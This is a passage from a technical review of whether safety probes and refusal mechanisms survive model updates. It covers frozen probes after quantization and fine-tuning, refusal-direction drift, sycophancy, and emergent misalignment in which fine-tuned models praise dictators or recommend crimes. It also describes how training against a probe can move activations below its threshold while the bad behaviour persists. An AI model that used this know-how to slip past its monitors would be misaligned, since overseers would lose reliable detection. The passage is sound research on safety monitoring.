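A frozen probe can fail on a new checkpoint for three reasons, so failure alone doesn't show that the mechanism has changed. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a probe flags any prompt whose first coordinate is above 2. In the parent checkpoint, a typical harmful prompt is at (3, 0) and a typical harmless one is at (1, 0). If an update moves both to (2, 0), the signal is gone. If it rotates them to (0, 3) and (0, 1), the signal has moved to a coordinate that the probe doesn't use. If it shifts them to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the probe still gives the harmful prompt the higher score but flags neither, because both scores are now below the threshold.

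AUC does not detect a uniform shift like this, as in Varshney's simulation. Training can produce such a shift. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training models against a frozen probe moved their activations across the probe's threshold, but the unwanted behaviour remained. To tell whether a signal has been lost or has moved, a researcher can refit the probe on the child checkpoint with new labels, or keep the old probe and fit a map between the checkpoints.

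### Frozen probes after routine updates

The privacy probe was one of four monitors Duan tested. The others detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts, and "refusal-compliance", the difference between unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained linear probes at six layers of both models, five per layer on different subsamples of the data, and then froze them.

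Five of the twelve updates were kinds of quantization. Three were adapters of a common type called LoRA, trained on general instructions, safety and removing personal data, and merging each adapter into the model's weights gave three more. The last was QLoRA, here a safety adapter trained on a 4-bit model. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. Duan decided in advance to count an AUC loss of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a probe as unusable if its AUC fell below 0.70.

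| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantized weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

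The difference between quantization and fine-tuning appeared in both models. However, the combinations are far from independent. The merged adapters are the same as the unmerged ones in another form, and almost exactly the same probes failed with both versions, so the fine-tuning results come from four distinct adapters per model. When Duan trained the safety adapter with three different seeds, the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024.

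The monitors also differed widely. Across all twelve updates, 57% of the privacy combinations had a large drop, compared with 8% for refusal-compliance. Part of this gap comes from how well the probes worked before the update. If the scores in each class follow normal curves with equal spread, and the class averages are δ standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The refusal-compliance probes started with a δ of about 3.5 and the privacy probes with about 1.5. Losing 30% of this separation would lower the refusal-compliance AUC by 0.036 and the privacy AUC by 0.084, so only the privacy probe would have a large drop. The last column below applies this formula to Duan's medians.

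| Monitor | AUC before | Median change | Large drops | Estimated loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 31% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 12% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 12% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8% |

The large-drop rates for harmfulness and refusal-compliance differ by a factor of four or more, but their estimated losses of separation are fairly close. Privacy is still an outlier. Duan suggests this is because personal data is a narrow feature that fine-tuning displaces easily, and notes that some of the adapters directly retrained how the models handle such data.

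The refusal-compliance probes may also be less stable than Duan's figures suggest. Bakker and Louizos (2026) ran a similar test in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, using prompts from the same dataset and two Qwen2.5 models, including the 7B model that Duan used. Fine-tuning on 256 or 512 refusal examples lowered the AUC of frozen probes by 0.05 to 0.10. Duan's median drop was only 0.005, although that figure includes quantization. This kind of monitor can therefore fail after one round of safety training even if it worked after a different one.

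### Refitting the probe or realigning the activations

Duan refitted probes for 42 combinations. The refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so in most of these cases the signal had moved rather than disappeared.

Realignment is the label-free repair that worked for the privacy probe. Duan fitted one map A for each model, update and layer, from the new activations x′ to the old ones. With a linear map, the frozen probe's score becomes

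wᵀ(Ax′) + b = (Aᵀw)ᵀx′ + b

Realignment therefore amounts to replacing the old probe direction w with a new one, Aᵀw, derived from how the activations moved.

Duan tried realignment on 216 combinations. 105 had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion for repair was lenient (recovering half of the lost AUC or bringing the AUC above 0.70), but the typical result was much better. For example, the harmfulness probes returned to an AUC between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates.

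Random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs both made the probes considerably worse than no repair. Duan also fitted the maps on prompts outside the test set, which guards against overfitting.

A refitted probe can succeed by using a cue that the original probe did not use. Realignment uses a map to translate the original probe, so its success is better evidence that the child still contains the information that the probe read. However, the map may reconstruct that information from anything correlated with it in the child. If fine-tuning removed a feature for personal data but left one for long strings of digits, the map could use the digit feature to restore part of the old score.

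Label-free methods can also fail when refitting the probe works. Bakker and Louizos describe each text by the angles between its activations and those of a fixed set of reference texts, which lets a probe trained on one model run on another. A probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct had an AUC of only 0.52 when they moved it to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. These were unrelated models, but the result shows that a failed transfer doesn't mean the information is missing.

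The same method made probes more robust to updates when it combined six layers: their AUC fell by at most 0.042 after refusal training. But at single layers of the 7B model, it did worse than ordinary probes, so much of the benefit may come from combining layers.

### Longer training and reinforcement learning

Duan's adapters changed the models relatively little. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used probes to read details such as a character's name or location from small transformers trained to predict simple stories. After 1,500 further training steps, the probes' accuracy was close to chance in all three runs. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant), fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored their full accuracy.

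Dingeto also tested how flexible the map had to be. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and recovering nearly all of it took a map that also stretched or mixed 16 to 64 dimensions. A researcher who allowed only rotations could have concluded that half of the signal was gone. This analysis covered three pairs of models, and only one pair consisted of two checkpoints from the same run.

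In each of the other two pairs, the models were trained from different random starting weights. An affine map restored the probe in all six pairs of this kind that Dingeto tested. A map can therefore restore a probe even when the child didn't inherit a mechanism from the parent, since two models can independently learn to represent the same information.

In other experiments, Dingeto found signals that had really disappeared. One kind of training pushed a model's activations towards an imperfect reconstruction of themselves. The model's predictions stayed as good, but even newly fitted probes lost accuracy. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M to keep certain words readable in its activations and then continued training without this requirement. At first, a new probe could identify with 99% accuracy which of 64 words had appeared eight tokens earlier. This fell to 32% within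 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, close to the 14% in a model that never had the requirement.

Reinforcement learning produced a more ambiguous result. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) examined successive checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model as it learned to write code. The probe read facts stated in the prompt, such as which task belonged to which person. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

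Refitting thus recovered about half the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this doesn't separate the loss due to rotation from the loss due to missing information. The refitted probe is also linear and learns from a limited number of examples, so it could miss information that is still present. In a related test on the same series of checkpoints, refitted probes showed no clear decline.

### Probes that keep working

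Some frozen probes keep working through much longer training. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Their best design was a small transformer that received the activations from every layer. A probe trained on the checkpoint from step 200,000 of OLMo 3's pretraining had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the final checkpoint tested. In another model, Apertus-8B, the AUC of a frozen probe fell from 0.781 to 0.743, while a new probe trained on the last checkpoint reached 0.786.

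A probe that added an adapter to the model's own weights was less stable, falling from 0.674 to 0.568. Linear probes performed poorly even on the checkpoint they were trained on, with an average AUC of 0.58, so we can learn little from these results about whether the linear probes in most safety monitors would keep working on later checkpoints.

The stable probe may also have relied partly on how difficult each question was, which is similar for every checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding noise to its weights, its average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe predicted a fall from 0.52 to only 0.46. The probe's AUC was still 0.76, so it distinguished easier questions from harder ones even though it did not capture most of the decline in the model's ability.

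In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace found a clearer example of a probe using a correlate. They measured difference-in-means directions for harmfulness in 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The AUC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, before the model could have learned what harm is. The directions had apparently relied on particular words, because the AUC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when Maruyama and Pace reworded the test prompts to avoid the vocabulary of the training prompts.

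A direction from the untrained model performed poorly on early checkpoints but well on later ones. It would therefore pass a frozen-probe test on the finished model, even though the untrained model had no harmfulness mechanism to persist. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse after post-training, while those from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both.

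Maruyama and Pace also assigned the harmful and harmless labels at random and repeated the procedure 20 times. The average AUC was 0.51, as expected, but at later checkpoints individual directions often scored far above or below 0.5. Because a single frozen direction can therefore get a high AUC by chance, researchers can compare its score with the spread of these random-label scores instead of with 0.5 alone.

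### Information the model doesn't use

Ravulapalli and Chadha give a minimal example of information that a model contains but doesn't use. Suppose the right answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the model's final activation contains Z exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is −2 or −1, so it always answers 0. A probe on the activation is right every time, but changing Z never changes the model's answer.

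Trained models show similar gaps between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer identified the right answer in 74% of cases where the model answered incorrectly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes on models trained on nested brackets could decode nesting depth, a distance within the sequence, and which open bracket had to be closed next. Removing the subspaces for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to be closed next destroyed it.

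If an update changed the depth subspace in such a model, a depth probe could fail even though the mechanism was intact. Conversely, a harmfulness probe could still work perfectly after an update stopped a model from using its harmfulness signal to decide whether to refuse.

A failed refit doesn't rule out a causal role either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. Patching certain activations in the middle layers changed the models' answers, even though probes recovered little information about the count from those activations.

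Testing whether the model uses the information therefore requires ablation or a transplant. Even to show what is readable, a refitted probe must be compared with a probe trained on the parent with the same number of labels. The table assumes that this comparison and the controls for the map are in place.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Fitted map | What the pattern supports | What else could explain it |
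|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks prompts well and flags the right share | Works | Not needed | The old direction still separates the classes | The probe may rely on a correlate, such as particular words |
| Ranks prompts well but flags too many or too few | Works | Not needed | The scores have shifted, so the threshold needs resetting | The spread of the scores may also have changed |
| Fails | Works | Restores it | The information is still readable but has moved | The map may rebuild the old score from correlated features |
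| Fails | Works | Doesn't restore it | The classes are still separable | The new probe may use a different cue, or the map may be too rigid or have too little data |
| Fails | Fails | Restores it | The information is still readable | The refitted probe probably had too few or unsuitable labels |
| Fails | Fails | Doesn't restore it | A linear probe can no longer read the information at this layer and token | The information may be non-linear or elsewhere, and the behaviour may be unchanged |
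| Works | Fails | Not needed | The old direction still separates the classes | The new training data are probably inadequate |

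## Does further training replace a safety mechanism or reuse it?

A fine-tuned model that refuses less often may have lost its refusal mechanism, or it may still have it but use it less. If the mechanism is still there, a small correction may restore refusals, and a monitor built for the parent model may keep working. If training has replaced it, researchers first have to find the new mechanism.

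### From one refusal direction to several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues switched refusal off and on with a single vector. Later work found more structure. Joad and colleagues, for example, measured cosine similarities of only about 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for different kinds of refusal. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, accept that refusal involves several directions. But when they removed just one direction from each of four chat models, harmful answers increased sharply in every model, so the remaining directions did not work as backups.

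An apparent rotation is harder to interpret when a model has several refusal directions. Suppose direction a handles requests about crime, direction b handles hate speech, and the cosine between them is 0.5. A difference-in-means vector from mixed prompts might be 0.8a + 0.2b in the parent and 0.2a + 0.8b in the child. The cosine between these vectors is 0.66/0.84, or 0.79, so the refusal direction seems to have turned by 38 degrees. But a and b are the same in both models, and training has only changed how strongly the model uses each.

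### Rotation during fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, see rotation of the refusal direction as a main reason fine-tuning makes models less safe. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models for ten epochs on a mix of logical reasoning and general dialogue. At successive checkpoints, they recomputed the difference-in-means direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original direction. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The drift tended to grow with depth in the Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers but also strong in the deeper ones.

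To test whether the drift causes the loss of safety, Du and colleagues added a penalty called ProCon to the training loss. Let r̂ be the original refusal direction at a layer, x₀ the original model's activation at a token of a training answer, and xₜ the activation at training step t. The penalty adds up

|r̂ᵀxₜ − r̂ᵀx₀|

over layers and tokens, and multiplies the sum by a weight α. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the direction typically drifted less and the models stayed safer, with no loss in task performance. With α at 1 or 2, the models were safer still but learned their task less well. An improved version applies a strong penalty early in training and adds about 1,000 safety examples, so its results don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

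This intervention is better evidence than a correlation between drift and safety, but the penalty doesn't stop the direction from rotating. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are 5 units apart along r̂ before training, and the penalty keeps them 5 units apart. Training may still separate them by 5 units along a perpendicular direction. The new difference-in-means vector then has a cosine of 5/√50, or 0.71, with the old one, even though the separation along r̂ is unchanged. ProCon mainly preserves how strongly the old direction is active. Its success suggests that later layers still respond to that direction, which fits reuse at least as well as it fits the idea that rotation itself reduces safety.

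Applying the same penalty along random directions, or along directions for unrelated concepts, would show whether restricting the activations along any direction protects safety. Du and colleagues also treat a cosine near 1 as the sign of little drift, when they should compare it with the repeat level at each checkpoint. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* also measures the vector's length and runs an ablation test, which helps to distinguish a direction that has turned from one that has weakened or that the model no longer depends on.

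### Relocation under adversarial training

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, argue that the amount of rotation doesn't explain how well a model resists attacks. They trained the base model Mistral-7B in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used ordinary conversations. R2D2 also trained the model to refuse a pool of adversarial prompts, and updated the pool as the model changed. They examined five checkpoints from each run, starting with the first that refused stably, which was step 5 for SFT and step 30 for R2D2.

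At each checkpoint, difference-in-means directions were computed at many layers and five token positions. Directions were discarded if ablating them changed the model's predictions on safe prompts by more than a fixed limit, and the remaining direction with the highest score for controlling refusal was chosen. The table shows attack success on a fixed set of adversarial prompts and the refusal rate on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

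| Checkpoint | SFT: attack success | R2D2: attack success | R2D2: safe prompts refused | R2D2: layer of the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 64% | 0% | 100% | 24 |
| Step 50 | 51% | 0% | 100% | 23 |
| Step 100 | 57% | 0% | 100% | 24 |
| Step 250 | 59% | 4% | 66% | 0 |
| Step 500 | 58% | 25% | 23% | 0 |

The early R2D2 checkpoints resisted every attack because they refused almost everything. On 60 ordinary requests, annotators found no helpful answers from the reference or step-50 checkpoint. As the model became more useful, attacks began to succeed, and the best direction moved from a late layer to the first one. In the SFT run, the best direction had already moved to an early layer by step 50.

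At step 500, the largest angle between the refusal subspace and its reference was 43 degrees for R2D2 and 53 degrees for SFT. Lan and colleagues conclude that larger rotation doesn't mean stronger refusal. But SFT rotated more and was less robust, as the drift account predicts. The SFT run alone is better evidence against that account, because attack success fell slightly, from 64% to 58%, while the subspace rotated.

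StrongREJECT, a different safety measure, gives more support to the drift account. It scores how much useful forbidden information a model's answers contain. From the reference checkpoint to step 500, this score roughly doubled in both runs, from 0.217 to 0.465 under SFT and from 0.126 to 0.264 under R2D2. Whether safety fell as the subspace rotated therefore depends on the measure.

The angles are also hard to interpret. They compare rank-3 subspaces, but a single dimension accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the candidate directions, so the largest of the three angles may mostly reflect noise. Each method has only one training run, and the main results don't include a repeat level for the angles.

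Effective rank, which here measures how many dimensions the candidate directions occupy, stayed near 1.24 throughout. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal did not spread into more dimensions. But they calculated it from unnormalized difference vectors, and activations in late layers are usually much longer than those in early layers. A few long vectors can keep the effective rank near 1 even if the shorter ones change considerably.

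The move to layer 0 also involved more than a change of location, because the best direction's total score fell from 1.91 at the reference checkpoint to 1.07 at step 500, and the part of the score that measures control over refusal fell from about 0.97 to 0.20. The direction in layer 0 was selected partly because late-layer directions no longer met the limit on side effects. Lan and colleagues note that the late-layer directions may still separate harmful from harmless prompts. With a limit of 0.10, a direction whose side effects rose from 0.09 to 0.11 would be excluded even though it had barely changed.

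Ablation gives a clearer reason to doubt that the same mechanism moved. Removing the refusal direction made Arditi and colleagues' models comply, but removing a three-dimensional subspace in layer 0 at step 500 of R2D2 made the model refuse more. Attack success fell from 25% to 0%, and refusals of safe prompts rose from 23% to 97%. The share of ordinary requests that received a clearly helpful answer fell from 25% to 3%. Judged by its causal effect, this subspace does not play the role of the original refusal direction. Ablating random subspaces in layer 0 would show whether any disturbance there pushes the model back towards refusing everything.

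Even R2D2's greater robustness depends on the test. When Lan and colleagues generated new attacks against the step-500 checkpoint, the success rate of one attack method rose from 25% to 61%. They did not generate new attacks against the SFT checkpoints, so we don't know which model would be more robust under this stricter test.

### Old directions in the final checkpoint

Coalson and Hong's experiment tests more directly whether a later checkpoint can still use an earlier one's mechanism. Their method trains a model to have several independent ways of refusing. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that controls refusal in the current checkpoint, then train the model to refuse harmful prompts while this direction and all the earlier ones are ablated. A second term in the loss keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's. The first direction comes from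 the original model and the others from intermediate checkpoints.

Adding each of the ten directions separately to the final Llama 3 8B's activations on harmless requests lowered compliance below 80% in five cases, and below 10% in three of those. Several directions from earlier checkpoints could therefore still cause refusals. But ablating all ten together raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%, so refusal no longer depended on any of them. A researcher who used only steering would conclude that training had kept the old mechanism, while one who used only ablation would conclude that training had replaced it.

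Training had rewarded refusal under this kind of ablation, so the 1% is not surprising by itself. It is more informative when compared with a variant of the method that ablated only the newest direction in each round. The variant's model looked similar under steering, with five directions again lowering compliance below 80%, but ablating all ten raised its harmful answers from 0% to 97%. Only the model trained with the original method has another way to refuse.

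In the final model, the first five directions had an average cosine similarity with the activations of 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful prompts and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. For the last five, it was close to zero on all prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced non-linear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss. It is therefore still unknown why the model refuses after all ten directions are ablated.

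### Directions built into the weights

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety* provides causal evidence of reuse after more ordinary fine-tuning. A medically fine-tuned Llama 2 model regained most of its resistance to one attack once its parent's refusal direction was restored in its weights, so its later layers could still turn that direction into refusals.

Later training might undo such a built-in change in the weights, or leave those weights alone and alter the layers that respond to their output. A researcher can distinguish these cases by measuring how much the edited layer still adds along the direction, and then steering the model with the direction again. The control is a copy of the model without the built-in change that receives the same later training. Coalson and Hong's directions survived further rounds of training, but this is only weak evidence that a built-in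 change would survive, because each of those rounds also taught the model to refuse.

### The claim that supervised training rewrites and reward training reweights

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose as a general rule that supervised fine-tuning tends to change the geometry behind a behaviour, while reward training mostly changes how the model uses the existing geometry. They studied sycophancy and repetition (getting stuck repeating the same text).

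They approximate the probability of the behaviour as

P(behaviour) ≈ σ(βᵀUᵀφ(x) + τ)

Here φ(x) is the standardised activity of a few selected neurons on text x, and σ converts any number into a probability. The columns of U span a low-dimensional subspace, which Wang and colleagues call a chart. The vector β determines how strongly activity in the chart affects the behaviour, and τ sets the threshold. Training "rewrites" the behaviour if it moves U, and "reweights" it if U stays in place but β, τ or the typical activity in the chart changes.

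To find the chart, they estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model processed the relevant text. They then used a sparse classifier to select the neurons that best predicted the behaviour. For sycophancy in the base model Llama-3.1-8B, these were 92 of 458,752 neurons. The main directions of variation among the selected neurons form the chart. They measured only the magnitude of each contribution, so a neuron that switched from supporting its layer's output to opposing it could look unchanged.

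Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behaviour. For reward training, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Averaged across both behaviours, the overlap between the trained model's chart and the base model's was 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 0.939 after DPO.

| Training | Goal | Overlap with the base chart | Sycophantic preference |
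|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | More sycophancy | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| SFT | Less sycophancy | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| DPO | More sycophancy | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| DPO | Less sycophancy | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| SFT, then DPO | More sycophancy | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| SFT, then DPO | Less sycophancy | 0.70 | 0.30 |

DPO may have preserved the chart because it hardly changed the behaviour. The two SFT models, trained towards opposite goals, differ by 0.32 in sycophantic preference, but the two DPO models differ by only 0.04.

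SFT also involved much more training than DPO. Its learning rate was 20 times as high, and for sycophancy it ran for 120 or 360 steps, while DPO ran for 60. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a rough guide to how far training can move the weights, was therefore 40 to 120 times as large for SFT. A fair comparison would match the methods on total weight change or on the change in behaviour. Every reward run used DPO, so the experiment also did not test whether reinforcement learning preserves the chart.

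### Repeat levels and controls for the charts

Wang and colleagues trained each configuration once and did not report how closely two measurements of an unchanged checkpoint agree, but their intermediate results allow a rough guess. After six steps of DPO, the runs that trained for more and for less sycophancy both had an overlap of 0.9498 with the base chart and a sycophancy probability of 0.3550. Opposite goals are unlikely to produce identical figures unless the training has barely changed the model, so most of the gap between 0.95 and 1 probably comes from the measurement.

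If the repeat level is about 0.95, the final DPO overlaps of 0.94 are consistent with almost no change. The SFT overlaps of 0.77 and 0.80 are clearly lower, which supports the claim that these SFT runs moved the sycophancy chart. These overlaps don't show that the training objective caused the move.

For repetition, the overlap seems to depend mainly on which neurons the classifier selected. The published distances imply that the charts in the DPO comparisons had rank 25. In the run towards more repetition, the overlap was 0.96 and the mean angle was 3.59 degrees. Exchanging one of 25 neurons would give the same overlap (24/25) and a mean angle of 3.6 degrees, the average of 24 angles of 0 degrees and one of 90. The other DPO run's overlap of 0.92 and mean angle of 7.20 degrees match two exchanged neurons. A sparse classifier can easily choose a different neuron with similar activity when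 the examples change. Repeating the selection on new examples from the base model would show how often this happens without further training.

Wang and colleagues used random neurons as a control when they compared sycophancy charts across 23 models. The average canonical correlation between models was 0.65 for the selected neurons and 0.23 for random ones. This is good evidence that the charts capture something the models share, but it doesn't show how much a chart changes during ordinary training.

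Another of their measures suggests that "rewriting" is too strong a word, because the base model's chart still captured most of the distinction between sycophantic and truthful answers after training. They projected each trained model's activity onto that chart and measured how well it separated the two kinds of answer. It did so 97% as well as the trained model's own chart after SFT towards more sycophancy, and 81% as well after SFT towards less.

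The causal evidence is stronger for repetition than for sycophancy. Increasing activity along the repetition chart made all 23 models repeat themselves more often. Steering had a larger effect on the tuned model in seven of ten public pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, so instruction tuning did not generally remove the mechanism. For sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B, scaling the selected neurons changed the log-odds of the behaviour by only 0.04 per unit, so doubling their activity would change the probability by about one percentage point at most.

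The classifier may also have selected some neurons that have little to do with sycophancy. Its positive examples were passages in which an answer agreed with the user. Its negative examples included the corresponding passages from truthful answers and all the surrounding text. A neuron that responds to any statement of opinion could therefore help the classifier separate the positive examples from the surrounding text.

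Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for reweighting is weaker than the evidence for preserved geometry. After DPO alone, the chart's activity and its effect on behaviour usually changed little, and the changes varied with the measurement method. Steering each checkpoint along the other's chart, as Ward and colleagues did for backtracking, would test the claim more directly. If SFT replaced the mechanism, the base model's chart should affect the fine-tuned model much less than that model's own chart does.

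## Do models made misaligned by narrow training share one mechanism?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. After they trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

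Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice can also make a model misaligned. Researchers can therefore train siblings, which are models that start from the same parent but are trained on different narrow datasets. Researchers disagree about whether the mechanism behind the misalignment was already present in the parent and whether all the siblings use the same one.

### A persona subspace in the untouched model

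In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf looked for the mechanism in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model answer a question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). He then ran the model on that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations comes from the description of the writer.

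Nadaf used 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). Across 24 layers, this gave 288 difference vectors per domain, and the four main directions among them formed that domain's persona subspace. Subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, against a chance level (k/d) of 0.00078.

Other contrasts also passed this test. When Nadaf replaced the two kinds of writer with two writing styles, such as formal and casual, the overlap was 0.801. It was 0.455 for different ways of framing the subject. Both figures, like the one for the original contrast, are more than 500 times the chance level. Formal and casual language differ in much the same way in medicine and in code, so a high overlap may only show that a contrast varies little between domains. It doesn't show that the subspace is specific to misalignment.

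Nadaf therefore tested whether the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace, combining the four domains into an eight-dimensional core for each contrast. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182, below a limit of 0.30 set in advance, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The overlap is still over 100 times the chance level for cores of this size, so the persona core has some stylistic content.

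This test rules out only the chosen styles and topics as explanations. A stricter control would use other personas, such as cheerful and gloomy writers, to show whether the core represents harmful advice or any description of a writer. All four persona subspaces come from one checkpoint, so the 0.513 measures sharing between domains, not persistence across checkpoints.

A random baseline was just as uninformative for the first step of training. Nadaf measured how closely that step follows the direction in weight space that most increases the model's preference for misaligned answers. The cosine was 0.019 for insecure code, thousands of times the random level, but it was 0.024 for ordinary harmless chat. In a more informative comparison, insecure code had an effect only about 7% larger than the same code presented as teaching material.

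### Removing and injecting the subspace

Nadaf also tested whether the persona subspace affects behaviour, using a version extracted at three middle layers before any harmful fine-tuning. After training on risky financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 27.7% of questions on other subjects, according to a judge model. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. When Nadaf instead removed a random subspace of the same rank, it was 27.5%.

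Adding the subspace's main direction to the original model raised misalignment from 0.0% at the lowest strength to 45.4% at the highest strength that left the text coherent, while a random vector of the same length caused none. However, this direction came from prompts about a reckless, harmful writer, so adding it is much like giving the model that description. The result shows that the original model can produce such writing, but not that fine-tuning causes misalignment in the same way.

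The removal experiment is more relevant to fine-tuning, but it also eliminated the trained behaviour. The ordinary fine-tune showed this behaviour in 90.2% of its answers about finance. Removing the subspace during training reduced this to 0.0%, a far larger loss than the five percentage points Nadaf had allowed. The removal may have prevented the model from portraying any bad adviser, in which case it never learned the narrow behaviour that was supposed to generalise. The two results are also not independent, because both use the judge's alignment score. The random subspace is a weak control, because it probably contains much less of the model's activity than the persona subspace does.

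Nadaf restored the subspace before testing the model. The model may have learned to give bad advice only while the subspace was missing, and restoring it may have made the answers cautious again. Generating answers with the subspace still removed would test this.

The test most relevant to persistence started with an already misaligned model. Removing the parent's subspace while this model generated answers eliminated 36% of its misalignment (95% interval 17–52%), while removing a random subspace had no clear effect. The parent's subspace therefore still contributes to the child's misalignment, but removing it at these three layers left most of that misalignment in place.

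The parent was already a trained assistant, so the subspace could come from either pretraining or assistant training.

### Similar changes in sibling models

In Nadaf's summary, Soligo and colleagues' *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for a shared direction after fine-tuning by comparing sibling models, trained from one parent on different datasets. The siblings' difference-in-means directions for misalignment had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. Ablating one model's direction in two other siblings removed 90% and 78% of their misalignment. The 36% from removing the parent's subspace is much lower, which suggests that fine-tuning adds something the subspace doesn't capture. The comparison is rough because the two studies address different questions and use different ablation methods.

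Nadaf compared three published sibling models, trained one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. After subtracting a common component, Nadaf measured how similarly fine-tuning had shifted the models' activations. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers.

Random directions would average about 0.014 on this scale. That baseline is too low, because subtracting the same component from all three shifts can make the remainders correlate even if the models share nothing else. Nadaf therefore applied the same calculation to random adapters matched to the real ones. These averaged 0.16 before the subtraction. After it, they averaged 0.11, and only 5% scored above 0.14.

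The 0.90 is far above this null, but the null uses random adapters, which haven't been trained on anything. Altaf's experiments showed that updates trained from the same parent overlap even when their training data are unrelated. Siblings trained on good medical, financial and sports advice would therefore be a better control.

Another of Nadaf's experiments shows why harmless training matters as a control. Nadaf trained one copy of the model on four kinds of bad data and another on four kinds of harmless data. The log-probability of fixed misaligned answers, relative to aligned ones, rose by 44 nats in the first copy and 38 in the second, so most of the change in preference was a general effect of fine-tuning. But when the models wrote their own answers, the judge rated 26.9% of the first copy's as misaligned and only 1.0% of the second's.

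### Three shared attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each fine-tuned model, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses. They then transplanted the outputs of 368 attention heads into the original model, one head at a time, and measured how far each moved the original model's activations towards that direction.

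Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, appeared in the top five for all three siblings. This overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since even layer-matched random lists would all share three heads in these layers only about once in 600,000 draws.

Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each sibling's top five heads with the parent's while the sibling generated answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. The last row is an average over ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

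| Heads replaced | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

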